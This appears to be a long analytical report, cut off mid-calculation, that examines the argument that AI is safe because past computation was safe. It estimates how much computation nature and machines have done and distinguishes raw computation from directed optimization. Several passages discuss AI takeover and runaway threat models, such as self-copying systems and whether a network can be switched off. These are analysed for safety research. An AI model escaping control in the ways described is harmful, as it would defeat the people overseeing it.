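# The argument that computation is safe because past computation has been safe

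## The argument and its premises

The argument from past computation concerns the safety of advanced computing, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Weather, living cells, calculators, operating systems and chess programs have all processed information, in enormous amounts and, in nature's case, for billions of years. As far as anyone knows, none of this computation has produced anything that escaped control and did irreparable damage to a civilization. Proponents conclude that similar computation in the future should be safe too.

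Computation here means a process that transforms information according to rules. A pocket calculator clearly fits this definition, but whether a thunderstorm does depends on which account of physical computation one adopts. On the broadest account, nearly everything computes. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity’s AI Future* reports a talk in which Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, takes this view, saying that all systems, natural or otherwise, turn inputs into outputs and therefore compute.

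### Four premises and a conclusion

In numbered form the reasoning is:

1. A vast amount of computation has taken place.
2. None of it produced a runaway dangerous system.
3. The computation that people now propose is relevantly similar to the computation that has taken place.
4. What has never happened in very many similar cases is very unlikely to happen in the next one.

Therefore the proposed computation is safe.

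Premises 1 and 2 describe a clean record, a series of past cases in which the feared event did not occur. Premise 3 adds the new case to that series. Premise 4 is ordinary induction, the inference that the future will resemble a long and uniform past. The argument needs all four premises, because a clean record doesn't help us judge a different kind of case, and is weak evidence even about a similar one if it covers only a few cases.

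"Very many cases" presupposes a unit of counting, or trial, which could be one operation, one program or one trained model. Training a single large language model is one trial if the unit is a trained model, but more than 10^25 trials if the unit is an arithmetic operation. "Similar cases" presupposes a reference class, the set of past cases in which the frequency of an event is used to estimate its probability in a new case. An AI system that writes and runs its own code belongs to the classes of physical processes, computer programs and trained neural networks, and to the much newer class of systems that act for hours without a person watching. Premise 4 does not determine which class to use.

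### Three bodies of evidence

The broadest version of the argument rests on physical processes. Nature has been running on every scale from molecules to galaxies, so there have been many trials. Premise 3 is the difficulty, since a hurricane does not look much like a language model. The most direct way to support that premise is Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence. Wolfram (2023), *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, describes the principle as holding that all systems, except those that always behave in obviously simple ways, are equivalent in the kinds of computation they can do. This would include brain tissue, electronics and weather. Anyone who accepts the principle can add that nature has already performed computations as sophisticated as any that an AI will perform. The podcast network TWiT reports a similar remark by Wolfram, that superhuman computation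 already exists in nature and in present computers.

Wolfram does not conclude that AI is safe. He expects people to coexist with a "civilization of AIs" as they do with nature, but he also expects surprises from it, perhaps some AI counterpart of a hurricane or an ice age. His reason is what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that for many systems the only way to learn what they will do is to go through the whole computation. Successful tests therefore cannot rule out bad behavior in a case that nobody tried. He also points out that human beings and their ancestors adapted to nature over billions of years and acquired senses and habits suited to it, whereas AIs are "new on the scene". So although Wolfram's principle would best support premise 3, he gives a reason to doubt that premise.

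Premise 2 is also a problem for the physical version. If weather counts as computation, so do brains, and Baldi and Segerie observe in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety* that human history shows natural intelligence to be unsafe. They add that nature and human societies have both developed defenses against it. The record of past computation therefore includes human wars, and it partly reflects the effect of those defenses.

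A second version draws on ordinary software, which people write line by line to do a known job. These programs at least resemble the AI systems in dispute, which are also software on digital computers. The third version uses earlier machine learning, in which engineers adjust a system against data until it behaves well enough, rather than writing out the behavior themselves. This is the closest comparison available, but it has the shortest record of the three.

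The more closely past trials must resemble the new case, the fewer of them there are. Counting everything since the universe began gives a large sample with only a loose similarity to the new case, and counting only last year's models gives a closer comparison from a small sample. Someone who states the argument carelessly can hide this tradeoff by counting the operations of stars in premise 1 and then thinking of chatbots in premise 3.

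### Who argues this way

Written statements of the argument are brief, and the plainest ones come from its opponents. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a short list of arguments he had read in articles or heard at conferences, attributing them only to "well-known AI researchers". One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for worry. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people, "so, by induction, it cannot happen in the future". Russell thought such arguments hardly merited refutation, and he did not refute them in that article.

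Yampolskiy (2021), *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to concern about AI, reprints both remarks along with a similar one about horses, which are superhumanly strong and which nobody bothers to prove safe. His own list of objections for later analysis includes the clearest short statement of the machine version: AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity and is therefore unlikely to do so in future. He attaches no name to it. The 65 years combine two kinds of evidence, because much of the AI of those decades consisted of hand-written rules and was more like ordinary software than a trained network. A longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), *AI Risk Skepticism*, mentions only in a footnote that some skeptics treat the absence of a catastrophe so far as a reason to expect none.

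Three people cited in the same survey have defended parts of the argument. Jeff Hawkins, who has worked on both brains and computers, claims that machine intelligence threatens humanity no more than computers do, which amounts to premise 3 for the software version. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that observation teaches more about the world than imagination does, and notes that the smart creatures we can observe do not tend to make themselves smarter. The computer scientist Edward Felten observes that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. Caplan and Felten use the record more narrowly than the four premises do, to argue against a system that improves itself faster and faster. A dangerous system might not need to improve itself that way.

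The four-premise form is thus a reconstruction from common remarks, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any of these people. The remarks also call for some caution, because critics collected them and tend to remember the clumsiest wording. The speakers are unnamed, so readers cannot check whether they had a better argument in mind.

Reconstructing the argument is useful because people rarely state all their premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and had human coders check the results for thirty speakers. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one supporting premise unstated. Speakers left out about a tenth of their factual premises, a third of their causal premises and two fifths of their definitions.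 If people make the argument from past computation in the same way, a listener will hear premises 1 and 2, which sound like facts, but probably not what the speaker means by "runaway" or why the speaker thinks the new computation will behave like the old.

### "Impossible" and "rare"

"Safe" can mean two things in this argument. The strong conclusion is that computation of this kind cannot produce a runaway dangerous system, and the weak conclusion is that such systems are rare. Russell's unnamed researcher drew the strong conclusion, saying "it cannot happen". The 65-years remark in Yampolskiy's survey is the weaker claim that it is "unlikely".

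No finite record establishes the strong conclusion. Seeing a million white swans doesn't rule out a black one, and premise 4, as worded, supports only "very unlikely". Establishing "impossible" requires a theory of what computation can and cannot do, and with such a theory the record is no longer needed. Asserting the conclusion without support doesn't establish it either. Russell quotes a claim in a report from the AI100 organization that superhuman robots are not on the horizon "or probably even possible", and complains that the report offers no argument or evidence for it.

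The weak conclusion is more defensible, but it is weaker than the claim that computation is safe. Suppose each training run of a large model carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.1% over a thousand runs and 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, over a million. Whether a small risk is tolerable depends on how often people take it and how much they lose if it goes wrong, and the four premises include neither quantity.

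It also matters which population dangerous systems are rare in. The forum post *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* is a listener's account of a debate between Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that powerful AI would probably kill everyone. As the listener understood him, Wolfram doubted that an arbitrary goal is lethal on average, and likened possible goals to possible mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some place in its environment. This is a second-hand report of an intuition. Even if the intuition is right, it concerns goals chosen at random, and developers do not choose systems that way. Alexander Kruel, a skeptic in Yampolskiy's survey, uses this point to argue for safety: AI is shaped by research and market pressure, which favor systems that understand what people mean. The same pressure also favors competence, so the frequency of dangerous programs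 among random ones is little evidence either way about the programs people choose to build.

### Three grades of runaway

Premise 2 cannot be true or false until "runaway dangerous system" has a meaning. Three grades of event are easy to confuse.

A breach is an event in which a system acts outside the limits set for it, whether or not it spreads or persists. A contained runaway is a system that spreads or persists by its own operation and does harm until people stop it or it burns out. An unrecoverable runaway also spreads or persists by its own operation, and it does irreversible harm on the scale of a civilization.

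A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, might infect thousands of computers, halt some businesses for a week, and die out when administrators fix the security flaw it used. This episode would make premise 2 false if the premise is about contained runaway, but would leave it true if the premise is about unrecoverable runaway.

People who offer the argument almost always have the top grade in mind, as when they say that calculators did not take over the world or that AI did not destroy humanity. Hawkins, as quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, distinguishes the grades unusually explicitly. He grants that an intelligent machine copying itself through a network could do great harm, but denies that it could kill everyone, because people can always turn the network off, even if it hurts. He thus accepts that contained runaways are possible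 but not unrecoverable ones, and he bases this denial on the off switch, not on the record of past computation. Yampolskiy replies in his earlier survey that computer viruses are already malevolent AIs of very low capability, and that nobody has found it practical to deal with them by turning things off.

The argument can be stated for the top grade alone, so long as its conclusion is limited to that grade. It is a mistake to set a high bar for what counts against the record and then call the technology "safe" in the everyday sense, which covers the lower grades too. The lower grades are also relevant to the highest. If smaller failures usually precede larger ones, a record full of breaches and contained runaways is different evidence from a record with no failures.

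### Why the argument appeals

Much of the argument's appeal is that it requires little knowledge. There is no agreed theory of intelligence, and most forecasts about advanced AI depend on disputed claims about goals, self-improvement and control. The argument from past computation needs neither such a theory nor those claims. Someone who doesn't know how a neural network works can still count past cases and look for disasters. The argument also puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts something unprecedented, which is usually where it belongs.

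The argument also resembles reasoning that scientists accept. Physicists defended particle colliders partly by arguing that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. Engineers trust a component more after a million hours without failure. People who doubt that AI is safe also argue from a uniform record. Koçak and colleagues, analysing Yampolskiy's podcast appearance, identify an unspoken premise that no complex software has ever been created and kept free of bugs indefinitely. From this and other premises, Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Yann LeCun, a more optimistic AI researcher, uses history for the opposite purpose, saying that every technological breakthrough has brought countermeasures with it. Both men extrapolate from an unbroken record, but they disagree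 about which record the new case continues.

So the argument's weak point is not its use of induction, and the usual quick dismissals do not refute it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that the absence of a precedent does not make a thing impossible. This is correct, but it answers only the strong conclusion. To a skeptic who finds no evidence that a superintelligence would wish to harm us, they reply that there is no evidence for either side, because no superintelligence exists. That goes too far, because the behavior of weaker systems is some evidence, though it is hard to say how much of it carries over to a superintelligence.

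This report begins with premise 1 and estimates of how much computation nature and machines have done. It then distinguishes raw computation from directed search for an outcome, which matters for premise 3 because the past may contain much raw computation but little directed search. Natural selection, ordinary software and machine learning up to 2026 each test premise 2, grade by grade. Premise 4 depends on what a record without disaster can prove, and on whether anyone would have survived a disaster to observe it. The collider debate and other arguments that the experiment has already happened in nature show how premises 3 and 4 apply in physics. The last test, also of premise 3, is whether past computation is a fair comparison for future AI.

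## How much computation nature and machines have done

Premise 1 is that a vast amount of computation has taken place. Estimates range from about 10^30 operations, for a year of work by the world's AI chips, to 10^120, for the observable universe. The range is wide partly because researchers count different things as an operation. Several of them calculate how much computation could have happened rather than how much did.

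### The capacity of the universe

The largest figure comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, starts from a result in quantum mechanics called the Margolus-Levitin theorem. On his definition, a physical system performs an elementary operation when it changes from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. The theorem says that a system needs at least the time

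Δt = πħ / 2E

for one such change. E is the system's average energy above the lowest energy it can have, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. The most operations the system can perform in a second is therefore 2E/πħ, so a system with twice the energy can compute at most twice as fast. Dividing the energy among many parts that work in parallel doesn't raise the total, because each part slows down in proportion.

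Lloyd applies this limit to everything within the horizon, the part of the universe from which information could have reached us since the big bang. He ignores factors such as 2 and π, and the calculation then has four steps:

1. The horizon is at a distance of roughly ct, where c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe, about 10^10 years or 3 × 10^17 seconds. The volume inside it is about c³t³.
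2. Matter has an average density ρ of about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre, which by E = mc² is an energy of ρc² per cubic metre. The total energy is ρc² × c³t³, or about 10^68 joules.
3. Dividing by ħ gives the highest possible rate, about 10^102 operations a second.
4. Multiplying by the age of the universe gives ρc⁵t⁴/ħ, or roughly 10^120 operations.

The density of the universe is close to the critical value at which it just keeps expanding, so the formula reduces to (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Including the ignored factors raises the answer to 10^123, which Lloyd treats as the same number at this level of precision.

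Lloyd estimates memory separately. The information a system can hold depends on the number of distinct states available to it, which is largest at maximum entropy. He calculates that the entropy would be 10^90 bits if all matter turned into radiation. If gravity can also store information, the figure rises to 10^120 bits.

Lloyd interprets these numbers in three ways. They are an upper limit on the computation that all the matter in the universe can have performed so far, and a lower limit on the resources a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. If one regards the universe as a computer, they are also the number of bits it has and the number of operations it has performed. He thinks the first two interpretations should be uncontroversial. He calls the claim that the universe has performed 10^120 operations "more controversial", because it is unclear whether a small step in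 a particle's evolution should count as a logic operation.

Premise 1 needs this controversial reading, because a ceiling on past computation doesn't show that much computation occurred, and a machine that nobody has built would perform the operations in a simulation. The ceiling is also very loose, because nearly all the energy in the formula is the mass of protons and neutrons, which ordinary processes don't change. On Lloyd's description, most of the operations would be particles moving and interacting, so that the universe is "computing" its own evolution.

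Lloyd's total also doesn't match premise 2. It includes every galaxy within the horizon, but the claim that nothing dangerous came of that computation can only cover places people have observed. Astronomers have seen no sign of a runaway system elsewhere, but they have examined only a tiny part of that volume closely enough to notice a small one.

### Life on Earth

Estimates for life are smaller and in some ways easier to check. The usual method is to count neurons. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, takes the two billion tonnes of carbon in the world's animals, assigns a hundredth of it to brains, and assumes a billionth of a gram of carbon per neuron. A neuron can fire about a thousand times a second, which gives an estimate of roughly 10^25 operations a second for all animals alive today.

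Kurian puts the corresponding total over the Earth's history near 10^40, but his inputs give a larger number. At 10^25 operations a second, the total would be about 10^42 over the planet's 4.5 billion years, or about 2 × 10^41 over the roughly 600 million years in which animals have had nervous systems. So it is best to treat the estimate as uncertain by at least two powers of ten.

Kurian thinks all such estimates are far too low because they leave out organisms without neurons and ignore what happens inside cells. Plants, animals and fungi contain protein fibers rich in tryptophan, a molecule that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. His group has found signs of superradiance in these fibers at room temperature, in which many molecules share a single photon and emit it faster than one molecule could alone. He uses the speed of this process to derive up to 10^13 operations a second for a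 bundle of fibers. He then assumes that each cell has a hundred fibers and that the total mass of life has stayed constant, and concludes that life on Earth has performed no more than 10^60 operations.

He conjectures from this that life's total computation is about 10^60, the square root of the universe's 10^120. The match depends partly on rounding, since his inputs multiply to about 7 × 10^58.

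The quantum assumption is the weak part. The extra twenty powers of ten depend on cells using the light to process information, and evidence that these proteins emit light collectively doesn't show that cells do this. A common objection to quantum computing in living tissue is that a warm, crowded cell disturbs quantum states before they can be useful. Kurian replies that an ultraviolet photon carries far more energy than the surrounding thermal noise, and that strong contact with the environment can sometimes preserve a quantum state.

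The energy required is harder to explain. Kurian calculates that a human brain using its fibers at the full rate would exchange up to 10^5 watts with its surroundings, whereas an ordinary brain runs on about 20. If each operation took one ultraviolet photon, life as a whole would need about 7 × 10^22 watts to perform 10^41 operations a second, which is several hundred thousand times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless cells recycle nearly all of those photons, the true number must be far below 10^60. Kurian presents the figure as an upper bound, and it can't support premise 1 as anything more.

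Another way to count computation is to use DNA. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) treat the living world as a large parallel computer and count one operation each time a cell copies one base, or letter, of DNA into RNA. They estimate that all life contains about 5.3 × 10^37 bases of DNA, give or take around two thirds, by multiplying approximate cell numbers by average genome sizes. Rough checks based on the DNA in soil and water and on the total carbon in organisms agree to within a factor of ten.

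The speed of this "computer" is much less certain than its size. The body of the paper gives a rate of about 1.6 × 10^39 operations a second, which assumes that cells are copying all of their DNA at once, at 30 bases a second. The abstract gives only a lower bound of 10^24. Both can be correct, because nobody knows what share of the world's DNA is in use at any moment. About a quarter of the genes are in use in a thriving population of the bacterium *E. coli*, and Landenmark and colleagues expect the share to be much lower in the wild. Over three billion years, the rate in the abstract would give 10^41 operations and the rate in the body 10^56. These totals differ by a factor of 10^15, so readers can't interpret an estimate based on the paper unless they know which rate it uses.

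The best-known estimate among people who forecast AI is the "evolution anchor" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra wanted a high-end guess at how much computation it might take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. One of her comparisons was the computation evolution used between the first neurons and human beings. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at a time, each with a nervous system equivalent to about 10^4 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly that of a tiny worm. Over a billion years, this gives about 10^41 FLOP.

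This agrees well with the neuron count above, but both methods assume that nervous systems did nearly all the computing that mattered. A program that reran evolution would also have to compute the animals' surroundings, which could take much more computation. The anchor is also based on the only planet known to have produced beings intelligent enough to make such an estimate, so evolution there may have been unusually lucky.

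### Computers

Lloyd also made a rough, deliberately high estimate for machines. He assumed a billion computers, each running at a billion clock cycles a second and performing 10^5 logic operations per cycle, for 10^8 seconds. That gives 10^31 operations for the two years before 2002. Computing power was doubling about every two years, so he put the total for all of computing history at no more than twice that.

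Kurian updates the calculation with ten billion computers performing 10^18 operations a second each, and gets 10^36. This too is a deliberate overestimate. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second is among the world's largest supercomputers, and Kurian assumes more than one for every person alive. He wanted to show that machines remain far behind life even under absurdly favorable assumptions, so the exaggeration doesn't hurt his argument, but it makes the figure useless as an estimate of what computers have done.

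For AI there is better evidence, because chip makers publish revenues and researchers can work back from those to sales. The research group Epoch AI expresses the total as a number of H100s, the H100 being the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives its maximum speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. If all of those chips ran flat out for a year of 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, they would perform

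(15 × 10^6) × (1.979 × 10^15) × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 9 × 10^29 operations.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a newer and somewhat higher figure. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months. The chips in use could perform at most 1.0 × 10^30 operations in a year, or 1.25 × 10^30 if all those sold were running.

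These numbers go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate in 2026, the stock will pass 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of the year and could perform at most about 3 × 10^30 operations a year.

Real output is lower than any of these ceilings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100 equivalents using their theoretical maximum speed, which actual workloads may not reach. It also counts delivered chips even if they haven't been switched on. But it covers only dedicated AI chips from five large designers, leaving out phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so its figure doesn't measure the world's total computing.

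Lloyd's figure of 10^31 for 2002 exceeds the capacity of all AI chips in 2025 mostly because the two estimates use different units. Lloyd counts single logic operations, while Epoch counts arithmetic operations on 8-bit numbers, each of which takes tens to hundreds of logic operations. Lloyd also assumes that every computer in the world is always busy.

### The totals side by side

| Source | What it covers | Operations | What counts as one operation | Kind of figure |
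|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | Observable universe since the big bang | 10^120 | Change to a distinguishable quantum state | Ceiling |
| Kurian | Plants, animals, fungi and other complex cells over the Earth's history | 10^60 | Change of state in light-excited protein fibers | Ceiling, on a contested assumption |
| Landenmark and colleagues | DNA transcription over three billion years | 10^41 to 10^56 | One base copied into RNA | Today's rate, extended backward |
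| Kurian | Neurons over the Earth's history | 10^40 (up to 10^42 from his inputs) | One possible firing of a neuron | Rough maximum |
| Cotra | Nervous systems over a billion years | 10^41 | One FLOP of equivalent computation | Rough estimate |
| Kurian | Computers, last two years | 10^36 | One logic operation | Deliberate overestimate |
| Lloyd | Computers, all history to 2002 | 2 × 10^31 | One logic operation | Ceiling |
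| Epoch AI | AI chips in use at the end of 2025, for one year | 10^30 | One 8-bit arithmetic operation | Ceiling |

The three-billion-year totals for DNA and the yearly total for AI chips are extrapolations from the rates and stocks in the sources. No row is a direct measurement, and since the units differ, dividing one row by another gives only a loose comparison.

With that caution, premise 1 looks true even if we leave out the universe's computation. A large AI training run takes somewhat more than 10^25 operations, so past animal nervous systems did about 10^16 times as much. The world's AI chips, at their end-2025 capacity, would need about 100 billion years to match that total.

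This lead could shrink quickly. Epoch's growth rate amounts to a doubling every nine months, and at that pace AI chips would perform 10^41 operations in a single year after about 27 years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because Epoch doubts that such growth can continue for long without a transformation of the economy. Still, "far more computation has already happened" is a claim about the present, so people who use premise 1 to reassure us about AI decades from now would have to check it again then.

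### Whether a rock computes

Lloyd and Kurian both start from the claim that every physical system processes information. If that is right, rocks and stars have been computing for billions of years, and the record of past computation includes far more than brains and machines. Philosophers have argued about the claim since the 1980s, mostly because they were asking whether a mind is a kind of computer program. If it is, we need to know what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

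On the simplest account, an object runs a program when we can match its physical states to the program's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), argued that by this standard every ordinary object runs every program of a basic kind. For example, a program might alternate between state A and state B for seven minutes: A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it is always warming, cooling or subject to slightly different forces. We can call its states in the seven minutes s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. We can do the same for any other sequence by choosing definitions that fit it.

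In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same form as WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that an object computes only relative to someone who interprets it that way, and that we don't discover computation in physics. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, if they succeed, it is trivial to say that an object computes.

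David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program specifies more than one sequence of states. It also specifies what would have happened from other starting points and, for most programs, with other inputs. Putnam's match covers only the seven states that the rock happened to pass through. If the rock had started in some other state, we couldn't work out from the match what it would do next, and it might not follow the program.

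Chalmers found that this requirement isn't enough by itself. An object can satisfy it for every simple program that takes no input if it contains a clock (any part that keeps changing) and a dial (any part that holds a setting). So he added that the object must have a separate physical part for each part of the program's state, such as each of thousands of memory cells, and that these physical parts must affect one another in the way the program requires. A rock has plenty of atoms, but the chance that they are connected like the memory of a word processor is negligible.

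On this causal account, what an object computes depends on the pattern of causes inside it. Rocks and stars still compute something. Every object runs a program with only one state, and a star plausibly runs a program that simulates a star, because each parcel of gas affects its neighbors in the way the simulation describes. The causal account therefore still counts many of nature's operations toward the total, but it limits which programs those operations were part of. Stars have simulated stars for billions of years without running a program that plans, learns or writes code.

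On stricter accounts, the star doesn't compute at all. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute, as a heart's function is to pump blood. The mechanism must also follow a rule that doesn't depend on what its parts are made of. A calculation can use electrical charges, gears or beads, whereas digestion depends on particular chemicals. Stars and weather have no function in this sense, so they don't compute. Piccinini thinks nervous systems do, but in their own way and not as digital computers. Transcription is a harder case, because it has a biological function but the RNA it produces works through its chemistry. Landenmark and colleagues offer their comparison with a supercomputer as an analogy, so it doesn't depend on whether transcription is computation.

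In *When Does a Physical System Compute?*, Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and colleagues (2014) define computing as using a physical system to find the result of an abstract process. To add numbers, for example, a person encodes them in a machine's physical state, lets the machine run, and decodes its final state as the answer. This works only if the user has good reason to trust that the machine's behavior follows the arithmetic. An astronomer who predicts a star's behavior does the opposite, using abstract theory to find out what a physical system will do, so the star isn't computing, although the astronomer's laptop is. Computing requires a user, though not necessarily a person, so by this definition the universe presumably did no computing before there was life.

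### What is left of premise 1

These disagreements create a dilemma for the argument from past computation. On a liberal account, premise 1 is true by a very large margin, but "computation" then means little more than physical change. The argument becomes an inference that the next physical process will be safe because a great many have already happened. A newly engineered virus is a physical process too, and nobody would accept 10^120 harmless particle interactions as evidence that it can't start an epidemic.

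If one accepts the triviality arguments in full, rocks and walls would already have run every possible program, including any AI that could take over the world, without causing harm. This gives no reassurance, because a wall that "runs" a program in this sense does nothing that an ordinary wall doesn't do. People worry about AI programs because of what their outputs cause, and the wall produces no outputs that anyone or anything could act on.

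A strict account makes the word "computation" meaningful again, but it excludes nearly all of nature's total. The total falls by 79 powers of ten, from Lloyd's 10^120 to about 10^41 for nervous systems, and computers add almost nothing to that. Defenders of the argument could return to the causal account, which counts stars as computing, but they would have to grant that a star has only ever run the kind of program that describes a star. The difficulty with premise 3 would then return, since nobody proposes to build AI by simulating stars.

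The most defensible version of premise 1 therefore leaves out physics and counts only the operations done by nervous systems, perhaps 10^41, and the much smaller number done by machines. This is still an enormous amount of computation, and it is the part of the past that most resembles AI. But it supports the argument less well, because it excludes the stars, which are the most peaceful part of the evidence, and still includes human wars. The 10^41 total also combines operations used to search for something with operations that only kept a worm moving.

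## Raw computation and directed optimization

Raw computation is the number of elementary operations a process performs, whatever their purpose. Directed optimization uses feedback to move toward a small set of outcomes in a large space of possibilities. If it can reach outcomes that undirected computation almost never would, the past safety of computation in stars and storms is weak evidence about AI, because AI developers direct their search. To assess this claim, we need to measure how directed a process is and account for life, the most productive directed process we know of, which apparently began without direction.

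### Optimization power in bits

A common measure comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure the size of the space they form, which in simple cases just means counting them. The optimization power of a result, in bits, is then

−log2 (outcomes at least as good as the result / all possible outcomes).

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so a one-in-a-million result, an example in *How to measure optimisation power*, scores 19.9 bits.

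Most designed objects would score far higher. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky imagines randomly jumbling the parts of a car. The result would almost never be a vehicle, let alone one as good as the original. A working car is an extremely improbable arrangement of its parts when judged by a preference for travel, and he describes an optimization process's power as its ability to produce this kind of improbability.

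*How to measure optimisation power* objects that the score depends on what we take "at random" to mean. Jumbling a car's atoms gives a different baseline from jumbling its finished parts, and so a different number of bits. We can also inflate the score by choosing the ranking after we see the outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 2^-30, so we could credit the coin with 30 bits by deciding afterward that it was aiming for that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to something only if doing so shortens our description of what we observe next. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because attributing a goal to it wouldn't make the description "it always lands heads" any shorter.

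One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure of optimization power ignores the number of trials. It does, and this makes it useful here, because it measures a process's result separately from its effort, which is what raw computation measures. A process can use a great deal of computation and do very little optimization, or the reverse. Neither quantity measures harm. In Yudkowsky's example, correctly setting a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed takes one bit of optimization.

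### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior over time. It is a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from anywhere in a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. Flint doesn't separate the thing that optimizes from the thing it works on. A carpenter and a half-built table together form an optimizing system, because if someone removes a finished leg, the carpenter will make another.

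The two definitions give different answers in some familiar cases:

- **A rock rolling downhill.** Flint's definition includes a rock in a valley, since it will roll back if we push it partway up the side. If the valley floor takes up a thousandth of the area, Yudkowsky's formula gives about 10 bits for reaching it. But his condition about shorter descriptions rules the rock out, because gravity and the shape of the ground already predict where it will go.

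- **A thermostat.** The heater, the thermostat and the room fit Flint's definition well, because the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. If the temperature could otherwise be anything from 0 to 40 °C with equal probability, keeping it within a one-degree band takes only 5.3 bits. The score would be 530 bits if we counted a hundred hours as a hundred independent outcomes, although the device would be no more sophisticated.

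- **A hurricane.** A storm can recover its rotating shape after a small disturbance while it stays over warm water, so it is an optimizing system in a weak sense. The shape is wildly improbable if the baseline is a random arrangement of air molecules, but not if the baseline is the weather over a tropical ocean in September. As with the rock, physics predicts the shape without any mention of a goal.

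- **Natural selection.** Yudkowsky counts it as a clear case of optimization, because it produces organisms that a random arrangement of matter would almost never match. Flint's definition fits less neatly. Populations often adapt again after a disturbance, but what counts as fit changes with the surroundings, so the target moves. Some populations die out instead.

- **Gradient descent.** This is the usual method for training a neural network. The computer works out how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors, adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the errors, and repeats. Both definitions include it. Training usually recovers if someone disturbs the numbers partway through, and it reaches results that chance would not. Random guessing would label 1,000 pictures correctly as "cat" or "not cat" with a probability of 2^-1000, so a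 network that gets them all right scores 1,000 bits.

The definitions disagree because Flint looks for robustness and Yudkowsky for improbability. A thief who guesses a four-digit PIN on the first try hits a target of 13.3 bits, but wouldn't hit it again if the bank changed the number. *Defining optimization* raises the opposite problem, that very simple systems which always settle into the same state satisfy most definitions of optimization, even though people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

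Neither definition separates all of nature from machine learning. The rock and gradient descent both move downhill, the rock on the ground and gradient descent on a surface whose height is the network's error. But a network may have billions of adjustable numbers, compared with the ground's two horizontal dimensions, and its developers choose what counts as low, while the low points on the ground do nothing in particular. Direction is therefore a matter of degree, and the target also matters.

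### Finding a 500-bit string

To see how much difference feedback can make, suppose someone has written down a string of 500 zeros and ones and we have to find it. There are 2^500 possible strings, or about 3 × 10^150.

If we learn only whether each guess is exactly right, we have to find an unknown 500-bit string by trying one string after another. *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (Omohundro, 2014) compares this task with Lloyd's limit on the computation the universe can have performed, using a figure of 10^122 operations, or roughly 2^406. Even if every operation had tested a different string, the universe would have covered about one part in 3 × 10^28 of the possibilities. Lloyd's earlier figure of 10^120 makes the share a hundred times smaller.

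Omohundro's title needs a qualification because he treats the universe as a quantum computer. His conclusion holds for a machine that tries strings one by one, but a quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among N in roughly √N steps and so would need only about 10^75 steps here. The string would have to be about 1,000 bits long for Grover's algorithm to need as many steps as the one-by-one search.

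Now suppose that after each guess we learn how many of the 500 bits are correct. We can start with a random string, which will have about 250 correct bits, and then:

1. Choose one of the 500 positions at random and flip the bit there.
2. Keep the change unless the number of correct bits has gone down.
3. Repeat until all 500 are correct.

When k bits are still wrong, the chance of choosing one of them is k/500, so the next improvement takes 500/k tries on average. The expected total is

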